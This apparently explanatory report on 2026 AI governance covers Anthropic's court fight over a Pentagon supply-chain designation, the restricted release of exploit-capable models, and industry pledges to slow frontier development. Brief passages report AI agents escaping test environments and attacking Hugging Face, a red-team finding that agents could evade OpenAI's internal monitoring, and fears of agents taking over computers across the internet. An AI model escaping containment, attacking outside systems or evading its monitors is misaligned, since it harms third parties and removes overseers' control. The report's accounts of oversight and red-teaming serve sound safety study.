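Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Rita Lin, the San Francisco judge, suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. The Washington court, which reviews designations under a broader law from 2018, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

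On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation, but it dropped this argument after Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, largely because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech.

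The government's procedure had also been poor. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the four-page assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

On 25 September the Washington court ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its functions to the government. The law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote. Anthropic may be unable to change a Claude model that the Pentagon already has, but it trains every new version, and the Pentagon can't use old ones for ever. Katsas also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motive.

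Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the same law as covering only deliberate subversion and deception. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing the other two judges had stressed how unpredictable AI models are. But that unpredictability is a reason for caution with any AI supplier, and the Pentagon was buying similar models from Anthropic's competitors.

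Together the rulings kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain but blocked the government-wide ban and the order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the government. The court seems not to have decided by early December.

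### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should choose among the lawful uses of a technology. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic. A military that depends on dozens of suppliers would also struggle to plan if each one kept its own list of forbidden operations.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, developed this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He had filed the only outside brief for the government in April. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. As an example from the negotiations, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to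 call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, this was a bad proposal, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a supplier to respond.

Amodei replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company was saying what its product could not safely do. This is a good answer on weapons, since an aircraft manufacturer that refuses to certify a plane above a certain altitude is not making the air force's decisions. The answer is weaker on surveillance, where Anthropic wanted a stricter rule than Congress had made.

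Even so, a company may ask for a stricter rule in a contract, and the government may buy from somebody else. Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to replace Claude. The argument from democracy supports that right, but it does not justify making a military contractor stop using Claude for its civilian accounts. Henderson pointed out that, on the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Elected officials would then dictate contract terms to suppliers, which is a much larger power than choosing between them.

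### A shared norm or one company's rule

Anthropic's refusal was costly restraint. The company put billions of dollars at risk, its rivals were free to take the work, and it had not backed down by December. Court records confirm what it refused and when, so outsiders don't have to rely on its own account. The restraint was narrow, since Anthropic still allowed offensive cyber operations and most other military uses, but it covered the terms the Pentagon cared about.

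The main threat to Anthropic came from the government, which punished the company for holding back and rewarded competitors that did not. It did Anthropic more harm than OpenAI or Google could have done alone. This fits poorly with Hobbes's view that a common power makes restraint safer by stopping others from exploiting it.

The two limits were at most a weak shared norm among the companies. OpenAI and Google both put language about surveillance and autonomous weapons into their contracts, which suggests they did not want to be seen supporting either. OpenAI even tightened its terms after winning the contract. But neither company insisted on a ban on autonomous weapons stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, and xAI apparently asked for no limits.

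The norm had more support among employees, though only a minority took a public position and few risked their jobs over it. Employees also had little influence on the contracts. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, and Google signed its agreement anyway.

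## Holding back models with dangerous cyber abilities

On 7 April 2026, while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but its skill at programming made it unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker steal data or take over a machine) and at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had tools as capable.

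The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Automated tests had run the line of code containing another flaw five million times without catching it.

### Who received the model

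Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three of the 11 launch partners, develop AI models that compete with Claude. The others included Apple, the chip designer Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and several security companies. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It did not name OpenAI, Meta or SpaceXAI among the partners.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The partners were to use the model for defence and share information and good practice with one another where they could. Anthropic promised to publish within 90 days what it had learned, and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

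Google, Microsoft and Amazon gave up little under these terms. Each got help securing its own products and offered the model to participants through its cloud service. Anthropic took the larger risk, since its competitors' engineers could study its best model while the public could not. Outsiders can also gain access more easily when a model has many users. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reports that outsiders had accessed Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems.

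### Flaws found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

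Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. At the same rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious.

Repairs were much slower. The projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. For flaws of every severity, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives 97 fixed out of 1,596. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

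After five months, Anthropic claimed 421 fixes in its public ledger. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found that the ledger's lists were inconsistent with one another and contained fewer than 421 public identifiers. Some fixes never receive an identifier, so the shortfall doesn't show that Anthropic invented any, but it makes the total hard for outsiders to confirm. VulnCheck still considered tools like Claude very valuable for finding flaws.

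### OpenAI relies on filters and vetting

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models' cyber abilities, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 together as among the largest jumps AISI had seen. To reduce the danger, OpenAI filtered what most users could ask and relaxed the filters for people it had vetted.

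OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. An ordinary user who asks for an exploit gets a refusal or a harmless alternative. A verified defender can get an exploit for checking that a repair works, within systems they are authorised to test. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with authorised attacks on live systems. OpenAI requires stronger account security from these users and monitors them for misuse.

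On 7 May, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had trained mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber performed roughly on par with Mythos in tests of cyberattacks. These facts suggest that the public already had much of Mythos Preview's ability in GPT-5.5, behind filters, at a time when Anthropic believed that no company's filters were strong enough. Mythos Preview was probably still better, since it led on two academic tests of writing exploits.

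Anthropic's decision therefore left customers for a rival to serve, and OpenAI was selling to them within weeks. That doesn't make OpenAI reckless, because the two companies disagreed about whether filters could control a model like this, and OpenAI had not promised to wait.

### Nine weeks to a general release

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also stated that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release.

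Seven days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In its launch post Anthropic called the safeguards "now robust enough". It had deliberately made them cautious, and they sometimes blocked harmless requests. Anthropic may have finished its last tests that week, but two such different statements so close together make its judgement look less certain than the launch post suggests.

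The public had waited 63 days for access. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The government reportedly believed it had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, Anthropic replied that other public models, including GPT-5.5, already had the ability in question. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, after what Fortune described as two weeks of work with the company.

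Anthropic's reply was reasonable, but it complicates the case for Glasswing. To the extent that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, withholding Mythos Preview had kept less capability from the public than Anthropic implied in April.

Restricted access has since become a permanent arrangement. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. In November it also paused general releases of new frontier models while it improved its filters against misuse.

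### Z.ai and Moonshot publish their weights

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can't filter what people ask such a model, ban a criminal from using it or recall it. AISI found that users can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The developer can therefore only limit a dangerous ability before releasing the model.

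Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. KrASIA reported that it delayed the public release by about two weeks for security checks, and at first limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares the model with Mythos 5:

| Test | Ability tested | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
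| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Developing attacks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

GLM-5.3 was as good as the models it was compared with at finding software flaws, but much worse at exploiting them, which is the more dangerous skill. By October it was the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity, and Z.ai could not enforce its vetting on anyone who ran their own copy.

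Moonshot showed little restraint when it released Kimi K3 in July. The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks when British and American government institutes tested it. For the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to weaken the model's underlying cyber abilities.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises how Moonshot limited the model's hacking ability. Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software and counted how many it could exploit within three attempts.

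*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for K3. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 percentage points of a 57.2-point gain over K3, or about one sixth. Much of the skill needed for hacking is probably ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep because its customers pay for it.

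Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Anyone can test the published model, but only Moonshot has the version trained on the full data, so nobody else can measure how much less capable the published model is.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot judged that K3.1 Pro met this standard because it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The capability this standard allows rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, much as it does under Google DeepMind's comparisons with models already on the market. The standard also compares models' capabilities without accounting for how much help a criminal could get from them, and a more capable closed model may refuse to help.

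### Why the companies held back

Anthropic's stated reason was that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe harm. There are less flattering explanations.

Fear of liability could explain why Mythos Preview was held back, but it was probably not the main reason. If a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital, the victims might sue. The same fear would explain the strict filters on Fable 5. However, a company worried mainly about lawsuits would be unlikely to publish a warning that its model could cause severe harm, since a plaintiff could cite the warning as proof that the company had foreseen the damage.

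Moonshot had a more specific legal worry, because about a week before it announced K3.1 Pro, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and to restrict tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The proposal alone is very unlikely to have prompted the cuts, since retraining a model of that size and comparing two versions would normally take longer than a week, though Moonshot may have known about the proposal in advance. The cuts would also give Moonshot little protection from such a law, because the model still exploits 81% of the flaws in a test. Moonshot may have made them partly to reassure the US government, since the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

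Another possible reason for holding back Mythos Preview is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The high price suggests the model was expensive to run. But a company that was only short of chips could have charged that price to anyone willing to pay. Anthropic instead promised $100 million of free use, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at its later prices. It also kept Mythos 5 for vetted users after it could offer Fable 5 to the public. A shortage could still have made it easier to restrict access, because Anthropic would have lost less revenue by turning away customers it could not have served.

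The danger Anthropic described was real, though it may well have welcomed the attention. Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity. A reader commenting on Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, argued that models like this only find further examples of the kinds of flaw in their training data. But if the ability had been mostly hype, AISI would not have measured such a jump and Mozilla would not have had 271 flaws to fix. Anthropic also published the unimpressive figures on repairs.

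Selling access at a premium is harder to rule out as a motive. Software companies often give a product away to win customers who will pay later, and several of the partners were among the richest companies in the world. Still, Anthropic chose participants by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that for most of the organisations added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company selling exclusivity would have had little reason to exclude a rich customer with unimportant software. Ferguson's suggestion that Mythos was a threat to Anthropic's rivals also does not fit well with Anthropic giving it to three of them, although OpenAI's absence from the list gives the suggestion some support.

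The filters on Fable 5 are the best evidence of Anthropic's motives. They turned away paying customers and annoyed others. Publicity, scarce chips and premium pricing give a company no reason to do that, but concern about harm and fear of being blamed for it do. Those two motives lead to nearly the same conduct, so a rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's restraint may not need to know which was stronger.

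### What the delay bought

A developer that withholds a model gives defenders time, but only until someone else publishes one as good. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity than in general ability, where Raschka found a gap of about three months.

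If Epoch AI's figure holds for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of the same ability should have arrived between early October and early November, 26 to 30 weeks after the Glasswing partners got access. Anthropic kept such models from the public for the first nine weeks, about a third of that period. After that, protection depended on the closed models' filters. The estimate is rough, and AISI warned that its measurements did not show whether open-weight developers would match April's jumps in ability as quickly as they had matched earlier ones.

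Withholding the model may also have slowed the open-weight developers, since distilling a model requires querying it. But the effect was probably small, because they could query GPT-5.5 from late April.

Nine weeks was enough to help companies that control their own code, such as Mozilla, but too short for much of the open-source world, because maintainers customarily get 90 days. The ledger lists 421 fixes in five months, or about 84 a month. Even if all of them were for serious flaws, at that pace maintainers would need almost four years to repair the 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic's figures imply. They may get faster, especially since many Glasswing partners now also use the model to write repairs.

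A repair also doesn't protect users until they install it, and before then it can show attackers where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used published repairs to work out how to attack six versions of Firefox before those repairs had reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

Some people called that autumn's wave of critical vulnerabilities "Black October". Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that it marked the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The wave came when Epoch AI's gap would put the first open-weight equivalents of Mythos Preview, but that could be a coincidence. Defenders with better tools also disclose more flaws, so a rise in disclosures can mean they are making progress.

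In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued, prematurely, that freely available models were making such restrictions pointless. A month later Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model at cyberattacks, was still far behind the American leaders. But a narrower gap would leave defenders less time after each future release, however long the developer of the leading closed model holds it back.

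Moonshot gained even less time by removing the hacking data. In Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so attackers already had a better free model than K3.1 Pro. The removal kept the best open-weight score in that comparison from rising to 90.5%.

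## The 2026 pledges to slow frontier development

A developer that withholds a finished model can still use it to build the next one, so restricting public access does little to slow development. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American developers began to endorse pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of models' abilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. By then AI systems were speeding up the research that produces their successors. In July, some of OpenAI's agents had also left a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage.

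### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Amodei warned that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people could understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the attack, but were more capable, could take over computers across the internet. Anthropic and other companies had had milder incidents, and he wrote that every frontier developer should act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

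Campaigners called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thought one would have achieved little then. The models of the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 did misbehave in ways researchers could study, and he believed an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

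His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier developer gives a team of outside safety assessors ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its rivals did.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that parts of this would be legally difficult without the government's support.
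3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and it is the part of the plan most likely to provide the assurance that Hobbes thought was missing. His precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. But those supervisors have legal authority, whereas evaluators at an AI company work there at the company's invitation.

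### The difficulty of China

Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but he wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American developers slowed down for a year or two while Chinese developers carried on, the Americans would lose their lead before finishing the safety work. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so his plan seems to depend on the third step, which is the hardest, or on some way of lengthening the lead.

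A US slowdown might itself lengthen the lead somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Amodei would keep the export controls on chips for a similar purpose.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that this would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei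 considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

The two governments have taken a small step toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei praised the White House for its part. A hotline could help after an accident, but neither country could use it to check whether the other had slowed down.

### Endorsements from rivals and employees

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with it the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

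These endorsements required very little sacrifice, since agreeing that the industry should slow down does not delay anybody's next model. They may still have been useful, because they gave Amodei some reason to expect that his rivals would hold back too.

Employees had raised the subject first in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. It has 1,386 signatories who work at frontier AI companies, about 500 more than the employees' letter on the Pentagon's demands had in early March. They include John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's co-founders. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research.

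The signatories wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but they did not ask their own employers to do so immediately. One added that pacing development would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic invited researchers from METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the researchers estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they thought help from AI explained much of the speedup. Their assessment supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down, and they could not have made it by testing public models.

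METR said in its published assessment that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company thought this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. That is still better than relying on Anthropic's, and METR has shown that it will criticise the company. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

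Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as Astra.

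The outsiders found an important gap, and OpenAI closed it. But a three-week visit gives weaker assurance than the continuous presence Amodei proposed, because a company can prepare for a visit and change its practices afterwards. Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were listed first and second on the 2025 paper about keeping models' reasoning readable, and Korbak and Wang had recently called for developers to protect that readability jointly.

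OpenAI and the three researchers gave the Associated Press different accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. All three feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

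Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can raise a legitimate concern and also break a confidentiality rule. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing what the researchers shared. Whichever account is right, an engineer who doesn't know which conversations with METR could get her fired will probably say less, and METR may then miss the next unmonitored training run. A developer could reduce this risk by agreeing with its evaluators in advance on what employees may tell them, and publishing the agreement.

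### Anthropic delays its next model

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait before using a new model to build its successors. The government could block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

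Anthropic had already begun to do some of this voluntarily. Its most important step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller experiments continued. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and to protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the delay, and he said Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed far enough by January.

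Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Besides pausing general releases of new frontier models, it promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models' capabilities.

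The delay gave rivals a chance to gain ground. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI, the delay could halve its lead. No law required the delay and no competitor had promised to match it, so it meets the definition of costly restraint.

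It is harder to say how much Anthropic gave up. The delay did not affect products it was already selling, so any loss of customers will come in 2027. Only Anthropic knows whether it would otherwise have been ready to start in November. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a stock market flotation on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. The transfer of staff may set Anthropic back more than the delay, because it also slows work on its existing models.

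### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI might take over AI research. In the model, human researchers and AI systems use computing power for experiments to develop better methods. Those methods and a growing supply of chips produce better AI systems, which then do more of the research. Nobody knows the right values for many of the model's inputs, so the group reports medians from a wide range of possible outcomes.

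The delay interrupts only one part of this loop, the additional help that Anthropic's researchers would have had from the new model during those weeks. They can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and in January they can use whatever they discovered in November and December. More chips will also have arrived by then.

A simplified calculation shows the size of this loss. Suppose a new model would make research faster by a fraction *g*, and it arrives *D* days late. During the delay, the company misses out on *g* × *D* days of research, measured at the old speed. Once the model arrives, the company works at 1 + *g* times the old speed, so its progress is behind schedule by

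*g* × *D* / (1 + *g*) days

If *D* is 42, the company ends up about 2.4 days behind if the new model would speed up research by 6%, and 14 days behind if it would speed it up by 50%. The AI Futures Project's simulation is much more detailed, but in this simplified version, its estimated setback of two to three days means that the missing model would have sped up research by about 5% to 8%. Anyone who expects a larger speedup from a new generation of models should expect a longer setback, and Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the setback.

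The calculation also assumes that Anthropic's progress determines when dangerous capabilities arrive. If OpenAI or Google develops them first, a delay at Anthropic may not postpone them.

A waiting period does more than a single delay because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over the research. So far Anthropic has promised only an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They concluded that waits of this length would not add the year or two that Amodei wants, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

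*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that developers use to make models more capable, which would slow the research itself.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
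| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% limit on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

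All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they share any errors in that model. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the number of days.

Larsen and Dean's proposal might also cost companies less than it appears to. In their example, a developer cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share used for serving customers from 19% to 51%, so it could earn more while it slowed down. An independent auditor would verify the figures, giving rivals assurance that they cannot get from a chief executive's essay.

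The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic has accepted a six-week delay in its own schedule to give the world two or three more days. That is a poor trade if time is the only benefit. But the delay also gives Anthropic a chance to improve its security before it has a more powerful model that someone could steal, and the estimate does not include this benefit.

### What OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI have done

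OpenAI has stopped training in response to accidents. On 26 September, Fortune reported that the company was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Such a pause also gives competitors time to catch up, but a company whose agents keep escaping has strong reasons of its own to stop and fix the fault. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to hold back than Anthropic's delay is.

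Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also proposed common limits on pretraining, based partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word or part of a word. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed level until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

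Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, does not correspond to any particular danger, and misses progress made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could manipulate the measure. In their example, a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and this model might stay within the limit because it would predict ordinary text badly. They still consider the idea good, though less effective than other ways of slowing down. The limits would apply to all developers together, so OpenAI has not given anything up by proposing them.

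Google has taken part in the talks with OpenAI and Anthropic but has kept releasing models. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. More frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster progress, but Gemini 4 Carbon, released to selected users in October, scored nine points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than the model before it. That is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's agreement in September that the industry should slow down.

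Musk's SpaceXAI was still trying to catch up. On 10 November, according to the International Business Times UK, Musk predicted that Grok 5 would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Anthropic's delay falls within that period. A company that is behind has little to lose by praising a slowdown, since it gains ground if the leader slows down while it keeps going.

### The antitrust dispute

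Amodei had foreseen a legal problem with companies agreeing on a pace. He wrote that the government did not have to join their discussions but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". On 14 September Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or for new laws before starting work.

Four days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. They claim that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, and hope to represent paying subscribers throughout the country.

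The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports. In their account, Amodei's essay was an offer, the replies accepted it, and Lehane confirmed that the companies were carrying it out. They use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not allege that the safety concerns are false. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

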